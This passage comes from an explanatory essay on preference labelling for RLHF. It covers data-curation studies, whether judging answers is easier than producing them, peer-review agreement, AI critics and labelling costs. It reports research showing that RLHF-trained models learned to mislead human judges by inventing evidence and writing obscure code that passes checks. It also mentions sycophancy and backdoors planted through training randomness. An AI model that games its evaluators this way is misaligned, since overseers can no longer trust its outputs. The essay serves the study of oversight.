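The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs, then used it with the best model from the first stage to filter the remaining millions of pairs. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two models kept and 92% of those they reversed. When two older public reward models filtered the pairs together, the figures were 71% and 60%.

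An experiment on an early version of the data compared curated and uncurated labels over the eight rounds of the first stage. The scores are averages across reward-model benchmarks.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone, with reversed pairs added | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
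| Filtered with human guidance, with reversed pairs added | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage still didn't produce a better model than the starting one. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a curated sample of 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Reversed pairs were very helpful with human guidance but hardly helped without it. This fits the arithmetic above, where each reversed pair is worth about 71% of a perfect one when 92% of the reversals are right, but only 4% when 60% are right. Yeh and Li's poor results with reversal may therefore be due more to inaccurate flags than to reversal itself.

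Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 for large-scale labelling, so newer models might narrow the gap between the AI-only and human-guided results. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The team acknowledges that its rules may miss minority preferences.

### Easy pairs or difficult pairs

Models can also help a developer choose which labelled pairs to train on, but studies disagree about whether to keep the difficult ones.

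In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset and used them to calculate the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, treating pairs with a high loss as difficult. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by 9% to 16% compared with ordinary DPO.

In a test on a smaller dataset, reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help, so Gao and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main problem. They argue that these pairs were beyond the models' capacity. Keeping 64% of the data worked best for a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

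Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the most difficult 10% of pairs instead. They ranked pairs by the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss. The loss rises as this gap shrinks, so the two teams used the same formula but kept opposite ends of the ranking. On four datasets, DPO on this 10% gave length-adjusted win rates of 17.9% to 20.6%, compared with 17.8% to 18.7% for the full data.

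The teams used different models to calculate difficulty and kept different amounts of data. Qi and colleagues kept only 10% of the pairs when they tested Gao and colleagues' method. The easiest tenth may be mostly pairs from which a model has little left to learn. A random tenth also did fairly well, at 16.6% to 19.6%, so much of the data was probably redundant. For training reward models, the full data beat the difficult tenth on three of the four datasets.

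Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, offer a partial reconciliation. They treated a pair as harder the closer a language model's ratings of its two answers were, and found that DPO did worse on harder pairs. But these pairs became useful when the team trained the policy to imitate the preferred answer. A policy learns little from comparing two nearly equal answers, but the preferred one may still be a good example.

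The minimum rating gap may not matter much. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised it from one point to five, which cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate varied by only 2.4 points. Most of the labels in these selection experiments came from models, so the results are weak evidence about pairs that people find difficult.

### How many human labels, and how good

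The percentages in these studies depend on how much data each team started with, so the number of labels is more informative.

| Study | Task | Share judged by people | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 6% | 9,700 pairs |
| Xu and colleagues | TL;DR | 7% | 6,500 pairs |
| Miranda | MultiPref | 37% | 3,900 pairs |
| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking | 15% | 280 sentences, several raters each |
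| Liu and colleagues | General reward model | Under 2% | 100,000 pairs |

The last number is an estimate. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Liu and colleagues say only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.

These figures suggest that several thousand well-chosen human labels can be enough for one narrow task, and on the order of 100,000 for a general reward model. The narrow-task figure could be too low, because the RLTHF experiments used simulated annotators who made no mistakes.

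The quality of each label matters more when a model extends it to other pairs. If 100,000 human labels guide the selection of 26 million pairs, there are 260 pairs for every label, and a habit that the annotators share can spread to all of them. To test the effect of label quality, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs in different ways. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the AI-written descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 points with the full rules and outside tools. The three sets initially differed by up to 0.6 points, which could account for the smallest gain but not the largest.

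To check the AI judge, a developer also needs human labels that were not used in training. With 1,000 of them, a measured agreement rate of about 80% is accurate to within roughly 2.5 percentage points. Separate estimates for facts, safety and style would each need a sample of that size.

Errors in human preference labels make it harder to tell a good AI judge from a mediocre one. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 80%. If the human labels are right 84% of the time and all errors are independent, the judges will agree with them 77% and 70% of the time, so a ten-point difference shrinks to seven. Using the majority vote of three such annotators would increase the difference to almost nine points.

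## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing one

Preference training depends on people recognising the better answer, even if an AI judge supplies most of the labels. People usually defend this reliance by saying that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, and some arguments for spending more on labels rest on the same belief. Almost anyone can see that an answer about garlic and colds rambles, but fewer people can tell whether it is medically sound, and many of those people could have written a sound answer themselves.

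### What the claim leaves open

Some tasks are far easier to check than others. An annotator can confirm in seconds that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but confirming that a legal analysis has missed no relevant case requires searching the case law, which is much of the work of writing the analysis.

How easy judging is also depends on the judge. A physician can assess the garlic answer at a glance but could also write a good one quickly. The fair comparison is between a judge and a writer with similar knowledge, and preference labelling often involves a less knowledgeable judge, such as a crowdworker comparing answers from a model trained on thousands of medical papers.

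Whether judging is easier than producing also depends on how accurate the judgement must be. If labels are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, each is worth about a quarter of a perfect label, so a developer can compensate by collecting four times as many. A company deciding whether to run unfamiliar code on its servers can't compensate this way, because one missed flaw can be enough for a break-in.

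How often wrong answers get past a judge also depends on how they were produced. Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrong answers. An honest writer's wrong answer gets past this judge 5% of the time. A writer who can make 14 independent wrong attempts and submit any that passes will succeed 51% of the time, or 99% of the time with 90 attempts. Reinforcement learning is closer to the second case, because it makes answers that scored well more probable.

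### Leike's argument

The best-known argument that judging an answer is easier than producing one comes from *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. He wanted AI systems to do much of the research on making them behave as people intend, while people evaluated the results. This saves labour only if evaluating research takes less effort than doing it. Leike argued that evaluation is easier in most fields and gave examples from five.

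His first example is a class of mathematical problems called NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm the answer. Most computer scientists believe that many problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check.

Leike's other examples are less formal. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and he argues that competitions would be dull otherwise. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time assessing employees' work than employees spend doing it, and if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would outperform their competitors. Academic reviewers spend hours on papers that took months to write.

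In most of these cases, the judge has evidence that an annotator lacks. A football crowd has a scoreboard, a phone's owner uses it every day, and an employer sees results over months. Leike acknowledges that the market for nutritional supplements works badly, because buyers can't test whether a pill contains what the label promises. An annotator with a few minutes to compare two answers about garlic is in much the same position as these buyers.

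Leike also lists exceptions, where judging is harder than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that the encrypted file contains one. Answers designed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the technique will miss it. Leike is unsure whether evaluation remains easier without feedback from the real world. If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

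He concedes that his examples don't prove the claim for alignment research, but he thinks they strongly support it. His main quantitative evidence is the agreement between peer reviewers.

### How much peer reviewers agree

In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Leike notes that the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and on 94% for papers chosen for a talk or special mention. He calls this much higher than the 70% to 80% agreement between OpenAI's annotators, even though reviewers spent about a hundredth as much time on a paper as its authors did.

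The comparison should be corrected for chance agreement. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the 882 duplicated papers. Two committees accepting that share at random would agree on 65% of papers, mainly because both would reject most of them.

| Judgement | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
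|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77.0% | 64.9% | About 0.35 |
| Accept or reject, without withdrawn papers | 73.4% | 61.3% | 0.31 |
| Choose for a talk or special mention | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.08 |
| Choose between two answers, with even splits | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

The second row leaves out 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Each withdrawal removed both copies, so it counts as an agreement in the 77% even though neither committee reached a decision.

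The third row probably corresponds to Leike's 94%. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Nearly all their agreement was on papers that neither chose.

After the correction, the reviewers agreed less than typical annotators do, even though the comparison gave them an advantage. Each committee normally had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who discussed the paper and could read the authors' reply, whereas the annotators' 73% is the rate of agreement between two individuals.

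Accept-or-reject decisions can make reviewers look worse than they are, because many papers fall near the threshold. Area chairs noted which of their decisions could have gone the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted mismatches on those papers as agreement, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%.

The committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.586, which allows a closer comparison with preference labels. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee has to pick the better of two random papers, then:

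agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

This works out to 70%, close to the figure for annotators. Leike's modest point holds, because a few hours of reviewing give real information about months of work.

But reviewers who agree can still be wrong. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. They would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first NeurIPS experiment in 2014, in which two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Seven years later, they checked how often other researchers had cited the papers from that conference.

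"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review" (2021) compared review scores with later citations for papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014. Scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05) among the 414 accepted papers. Among 680 rejected papers that were later published elsewhere, higher-scoring papers received more citations. The paper concludes that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Even so, the pattern resembles preference labelling, where people separate good answers from bad ones much more reliably than they rank two good ones.

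When researchers who had written several NeurIPS papers together ranked them, they disagreed on which paper was better in about a third of comparisons. Judging research seems to be a separate skill from producing it, and people can lack it even when they know the work well.

### Wentworth's counterexample and Christiano's replies

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the mathematical part of the argument. Problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to check, so NP problems show only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy, which is a much weaker claim.

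His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. Producing an answer is easy, since a program that prints a single word and ends will do, but no general method can judge, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied that the judge doesn't have to accept arbitrary answers. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would require precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall". But anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, so you can avoid the difficulty by asking for a taller one. Similarly, you can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop.

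A related remedy is to require evidence with the answer. One commenter pointed out that multiplying two large primes is easy, while confirming that a number is the product of two primes can be very hard. If the writer must also supply the two primes, the check becomes easy. Similarly, an annotator can assess the garlic answer more easily if it quotes a medical source and gives the page.

Wentworth responded that sending back unclear cases works poorly against an adversary, who looks for answers that seem clear but are wrong. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing a problem, he said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under such a rule either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is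 enough for delegating work to AI.

They came closest to a common framework on computer security, where a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. Christiano accepts that confirming the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But once someone correctly identifies a flaw, others can usually confirm it easily, so he would use a second AI system to search for flaws and have people check its reports.

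As another commenter objected, confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none remain. A reviewer who fixes ten reported problems may not know whether there was an eleventh.

Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about how much the lack of known counterexamples proves. Christiano asked for an example of a software flaw that people struggle to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly miss such examples even if they were common, so the lack of them is very weak evidence. Christiano responded by looking at fields where the truth eventually becomes known. Someone who claims to have found a security flaw, for instance, can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody understood the explanation. He had also looked at some results from a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople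 could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

Ordinary preference labelling includes few of Christiano's safeguards. The annotator usually sees two finished answers, without a list of possible flaws, and often has to choose one even if neither is clear enough to judge. Christiano's replies are therefore a good argument for changing the annotation task, but a weaker one for trusting labels collected in the usual format.

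### Easier for a model to learn

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference in difficulty between judging an answer and producing one to explain why RLHF often gives better results than DPO on the same labels. This is puzzling because the reward model learns only from those labels and can't add information about what people prefer.

One hypothesis is that a rule for recognising good answers can be simpler than a rule for writing them. If so, a reward model can learn the simpler rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that score well under that rule, whereas DPO has to find a good policy directly from the labelled pairs.

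To test this explanation, they removed the gap in two ways. First, they trained models to write two-word summaries, so that writing was no longer much harder than judging. Second, they rewarded summaries for matching the wording of a reference summary. To score such a summary without seeing the reference, a reward model has to roughly predict the reference, which is about as hard as writing it. In both cases, the advantage of learning through a reward model disappeared, as the explanation predicts.

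In these experiments, "easier" means that a model needs fewer examples to learn the rule, whether or not the annotators chose correctly. "Prefer the longer answer" is simpler than almost any rule for judging accuracy, so a reward model could learn that bias especially easily. The gap in difficulty between judging and producing answers, which makes RLHF efficient, can therefore also help it pass annotators' biases on to the model.

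### Judges against a trained policy

Wentworth's concern about adversaries applies even when a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how ordinary preference training affects people's ability to judge answers. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions.

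RLHF made people more likely to believe the models' answers were right, but it did not make the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about passages and by 18.3 points for programs. Some models learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Others wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests that people tended to try.

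Although the tasks had not become harder to solve, judging became less reliable because the answers came from a policy trained to win approval. The difficulty of judging therefore depends on the model that produced the answers as well as on the task, so a developer can't measure it once with an early model's answers and assume it will stay the same.

The time limits probably made the effect larger, because someone with an hour and a full set of tests would catch many of these errors. But paid annotators also work under time limits, and the experiment used a standard training process rather than one designed to produce deceptive answers.

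Leike described the underlying problem in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. RLHF trains a model to avoid mistakes that people would find. Developers want the model to avoid everything it can recognise as a mistake, but the labels don't distinguish between these two goals when annotators miss an error. Leike also said he did not expect RLHF to keep working as models take on tasks that people understand less well.

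### Help with finding flaws

Leike proposes giving the judge an AI assistant. If one model writes a large program, a person may be unable to find the bugs in it. A second model can point to a line and give an input that makes the program fail, so the person only has to check that report. This is the same idea as Christiano's second system.

The first substantial test was *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which Leike co-authored. The team trained a language model to write critiques of summaries. People looking for flaws in the summaries found about 50% more when they were shown the critiques. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, reported that the critiques helped with summaries written by people, summaries written by models, and summaries in which a person had planted a subtle flaw.

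The model was not better than people at the task, and the task was not especially hard. Leike suggests that the model's critiques may have helped because the annotators were not very careful, or because even weak models are good at noticing random flaws. If carelessness was the reason, the critiques would be less helpful to an annotator who already checks every sentence.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a critic model on programs in which contractors had inserted bugs, so the researchers knew which bugs it should find. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. When the mistakes were ones models had made naturally, annotators preferred the critic's reviews to human reviews in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made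 fewer false reports than the critic alone and caught about as many bugs.

Both experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their results are weak evidence of how many flaws a current critic would find. But they support Christiano's narrower point that people can make good use of a specific objection they would not have thought of.

If an annotator finds 40% of the flaws alone, finding 50% more with an assistant brings the share to 60%, which leaves 40% undetected. A policy trained on those judgements will make fewer of the errors that were caught, but the missed ones will remain or become more common. In his essay, Leike notes that models could sometimes detect a flaw without giving a critique that exposed it. This gap was small in the experiments on summaries, but it did not shrink as models grew.

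In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended a way to measure whether an assistant helps people judge answers. Researchers take a real answer, make a second version with a hidden flaw, and show each judge only one of the two. Some judges work alone and others have an assistant. Because the researchers know which version is worse, they can measure accuracy even on tasks that are hard for people. A member of the audience pointed out that an assistant may recognise signs that someone has altered the text without understanding what is wrong with it, and would then do worse on natural errors.

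Leike also imagined extending the method in levels. People would judge simple tasks alone, use an assistant trained on those tasks to help judge harder ones, and then use the resulting models as assistants for still harder tasks. He acknowledged that people would eventually have to rely on an assistant whose work they couldn't evaluate directly, and that he didn't know how to tell reliably when to trust it.

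### Judging research before the results are in

Research proposals are a demanding test of Leike's claim, because he meant it to apply to alignment research and because nobody can run a proposal to see if it works. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

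Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question, which is barely better than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 49%. Agreement was higher when a researcher was strongly confident, at 59% before discussion and 68% after, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence.

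The team built a benchmark of 92 pairs from strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. Researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the original judge agreed with an estimated 77% of the labels. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Because the team selected these pairs for a clear winner, the earlier 53% is a better guide to how often two experts would agree about an ordinary pair.

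Language models did much worse than the experts. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and most of the others were no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Models have evidently not improved as much at predicting these experts' preferences as they have at general tasks.

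The models often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, which caused some of their errors. Their instructions, the same ones the researchers had, were not to do this. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the proposals answered different questions. Preference training nearly always compares answers to the same prompt, so this weakness could matter for AI feedback, but 18 pairs is a very small sample.

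A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while the models wrote fairly short responses and couldn't search the web. More effort might well help, since Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. But a crowdworker comparing two long answers may have less than ten minutes.

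Two other studies found that research proposals are hard to judge. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared a model's proposals with ones based on published papers. They were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of pairs, while three people choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would be unanimous 11% of the time.

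*SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' judgements. Under a standard prompt, the older open model Llama 3.3 70B approved every sound proposal but identified only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose from 53% to 65%, so the stricter prompt did more than make the model reject everything, but the model still approved many unsound proposals and rejected many sound ones.

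If a quick experiment can show how well a proposal works, nobody has to judge it on paper. Anthropic built automated researchers that propose a way to fix a failure in another model, train that model for about half an hour and measure the result on safety benchmarks. Anthropic contrasts this with tasks where a researcher's errors go unnoticed because human judgement is flawed.

An automated researcher with a test that scores its ideas can try many of them and keep whatever improves the score, even if nobody could have picked the best idea in advance. Without such a test, judging a proposal could be harder than writing one.

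### Where the claim holds

| Kind of task | Is judging easier? | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, exact format rules, code with thorough tests | Yes, by a wide margin | A test that covers what the developer wants |
| Tone, clarity and personal taste | Usually | Annotators who resemble the intended users |
| Short factual claims | Often | Time, sources and enough knowledge to use them |
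| Long reports and code that nobody can run | For confirming a reported flaw, but often not for ruling out all flaws | Evidence from the writer and help from a critic |
| Research proposals and long-term plans | Not established | Results, or experts who have time to investigate |

The claim that judging is easier than producing is in one respect strongest for personal taste, because the developer wants to know the reader's own reaction. Someone who can't write poetry can still say which of two poems they enjoyed more. They may choose inconsistently, but no outside expert can overrule their choice.

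On factual questions, by contrast, an annotator's approval is only a proxy for the truth. Labels that are right about 80% of the time, like the ordinary raters' majority votes in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, can be useful for training even when the annotators couldn't have written the answers. But they are a poor basis for certifying a particular answer as safe to rely on.

Training can also move a task from an easier row of the table to a harder one. Early in training, a wrong answer about garlic may be clumsy enough for most annotators to notice. After many rounds of training on annotators' approval, the remaining wrong answers are more likely to be fluent, confident and backed by plausible evidence. Late in training, developers therefore need slower and better-informed checks than at the start, including some by judges whose verdicts are never used in the reward.

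## Whether labelling is under-funded

The complaint that AI developers neglect labelling can mean that data work has low status, that developers spend little on it, or that an extra dollar spent on labels would improve a model more than an extra dollar spent on computing power or model research. Only the third claim would show that labelling is under-funded, because low-status work can be well funded and a small budget can be large enough.

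### Low status

The usual source for the complaint about status is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), which reports interviews from 2020 with 53 people who built AI systems for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, suicide prevention and landslide detection. The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three of the interviewees worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the US, and 14 in East and West Africa.

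The researchers, all at Google, call data the most under-valued part of AI. Of the people they interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a data problem that compounds and causes harm later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when there were specks of dust on the image.

These interviews are only indirect evidence about RLHF. They took place two years before OpenAI published its method for chat models. More than half the interviewees worked at startups, often in places where good data barely existed, whereas a leading laboratory can easily order another 10,000 comparisons. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals. The interview topics were also all about data, so the 92% figure doesn't show whether bad data caused more trouble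 than badly chosen models.

Delayed damage also occurs in preference-based fine-tuning. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, became obvious only after release. If the harm from poor data appears late and far from its cause, people who prevent it will get little credit. But Sambasivan and colleagues also note that developers often spend a great deal of time on data despite its low status, so its status doesn't reliably indicate how much effort goes into it.

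Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, repeated the complaint in *Thinking about High-Quality Human Data* (2024), writing that the field knows the value of good data but still gives the "subtle impression" that everyone would rather work on models. This is an experienced researcher's impression, and its wording comes from the title of the 2021 paper, so it isn't independent evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly criticise research that combines labels without first testing them.

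Low status could lead to under-funding if able researchers avoid data work, or if managers who built their careers on modelling misjudge what labels are worth. A company can offset the first problem by paying researchers more for data work. Evidence on pay and promotion would help show whether companies do this, but the interviews don't provide any.

### Two founders look for customers

A more direct test of whether labelling is neglected is whether anyone would pay for better data. Two recent graduates spent about half the summer of 2022 considering whether to found an organisation that would produce human data for alignment research. The idea had won a prize in a competition held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. They interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom they chose because their work needed such data. To avoid polite encouragement, they tried to ask concrete,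 factual questions rather than whether better data would be valuable.

One researcher sounded like an ideal customer. Their team had passed up many projects because it couldn't get good enough human feedback, and it would have paid about three times its current rate for much better feedback. On a recent project, the researcher had spent a month writing test items, screening annotators and adjusting instructions, and thought an outside organisation might have cut that to as little as a day.

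However, the researcher hadn't yet tried Surge AI, a data company whose customers were mostly happy with it. One of the missing projects also needed software engineers to judge the quality of code, and their time would have been too expensive with any supplier.

For WebGPT, OpenAI used demonstrations and comparisons to train GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Someone at OpenAI estimated that about 60% of the team's effort went into collecting data. Weighting the effort by talent barely changed the figure, so the team evidently hadn't left the work to its most junior members.

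OpenAI researchers said that raising quality further would take a lot of their own time, not money alone. One found that explaining an idea reliably to contractors was often more work than doing the task personally. Staff at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, blamed most of the difficulty on people being slower and messier than code, rather than on the supplier.

The founders gave up the idea because no laboratory called data collection a key bottleneck that it would work hard to remove. Large laboratories were building their own data teams, and existing companies served the rest reasonably well. Even if the organisation did unusually well, the founders expected it to have only about ten people after five years. When they asked researchers what was holding back their work, many named a shortage of skilled people, most often in machine learning. The Future Fund then dropped the idea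 from its list.

Fifteen interviews from 2022 are weak evidence of what the leading laboratories need in 2026. The founders were also asking whether the market had room for another supplier, which is a narrower question than whether laboratories buy enough labels. They still considered it plausible that skilled human feedback was neglected. But their interviews suggest that researchers' attention was scarcer than money, and a larger labelling budget does little good if nobody has time to read the first batch of labels and rewrite the instructions.

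### What the market figures measure

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much in 2024 as the computing power for training leading models. The two totals cover very different things, so the ratio alone does not rule out under-funding of labelling.

For labelling, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated revenues of companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. Those revenues cover all sales to all customers, including preference labels, worked solutions and images marked up for self-driving cars. They include the companies' profits but leave out what developers spend on annotators they employ directly and on their own researchers' time.

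The computing figure is the sum of the reported costs of the final training runs behind released models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. It excludes the cost of experiments, failed runs and building data centres. The ratio therefore compares a whole industry's annual sales with the cost of a handful of training runs.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the 88 largely to Mercor, whose annual revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. Total spending can't have grown by that factor, because Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so a company of Mercor's size could have had only a small effect on the total. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which one very fast-growing startup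 can dominate.

The two case studies depend heavily on an assumed price of $100 per sample for human labels. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples. At the assumed price, human labels would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, the computing cost $360 and labels for 600 samples would have cost $60,000.

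Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing even if the price they use for data were ten times too high. But M1's data would cost less than its computing at any price below $3.57 a sample, and a simple comparison between two answers can cost less than that. Both examples also involve tasks with checkable answers rather than preference labels, and neither includes the cost of building the starting model.

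### Developers' own accounts

Figures from inside companies give a different picture. Epoch AI, a research group, broke down the spending of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). This table combines staff and all other spending in one column because the Anthropic figures don't separate them.

| Company and period | Total | Computing for research and training | Computing for serving users | Staff and everything else |
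|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | $38 million | $134 million |
| Zhipu, January to June 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | $9 million | $120 million |

None of the three companies lists data as a separate expense. Even if everything in the last column had been spent on data, each company would have spent more on computing for research and training. Actual data spending must be much lower, because that column also covers salaries. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax outsources its data labelling, but the company also outsources content moderation and digital marketing.

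Data annotation apparently made up about 6% to 7% of Zhipu's research and development costs, while computing reached 72% in the first half of 2025, according to Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blogger's reading of the company's prospectus. Computing would then have cost 10 to 12 times as much as annotation. Annotation's share implies spending of about $15 million to $18 million, which is consistent with Epoch AI's breakdown, where $48 million is left after computing and staff.

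The blogger found the share puzzlingly low and suggested that Zhipu might use a lot of synthetic data or pay very little for labour. Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in the whole of 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. If the share stayed the same, annotation cost roughly 200 million yuan, or a little under $30 million.

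So the ratio of 3.1 to 1 in favour of data and the ratio of at least 10 to 1 in favour of computing can both be right. Zhu and Kang count only the last run for each model, while Zhipu's accounts also include earlier experiments. A developer deciding how to divide its research budget needs the comparison that includes those experiments.

### The market in 2026

Spending on data has grown quickly since then. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, estimates that data vendors' combined sales are roughly $7 billion a year as of 2026, not counting work that laboratories do themselves. He mentions a rumour that Mercor, founded three years earlier, has reached $2 billion in revenue. He expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

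Spending on computing has grown too. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives $18.808 billion for the first nine months. DePue's figure for the data industry's revenue from all customers would come to about $5.3 billion over nine months, so Anthropic alone spent about 3.6 times as much on computing as all the vendors took in.

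Much of that computing was not used for training. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), describes computing power as necessary to develop, train, improve and deploy its models, and the expense covers all of these. About 60% of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 were for research and training, according to Epoch AI. The same share of the total for the first half of 2026 would be $5.4 billion. The true share was probably lower, because revenue grew so fast that serving customers must have taken up more of the capacity. Even a 30% share would be $2.7 billion, compared with about $3.5 billion in sales for all data vendors combined over the same six months.

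Anthropic also paid a premium for extra computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company evidently expected a high return on the added capacity, but some of that return may have come from serving paying customers, so the purchase doesn't show that computing improves a model more than labels would.

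### The share that goes on preferences

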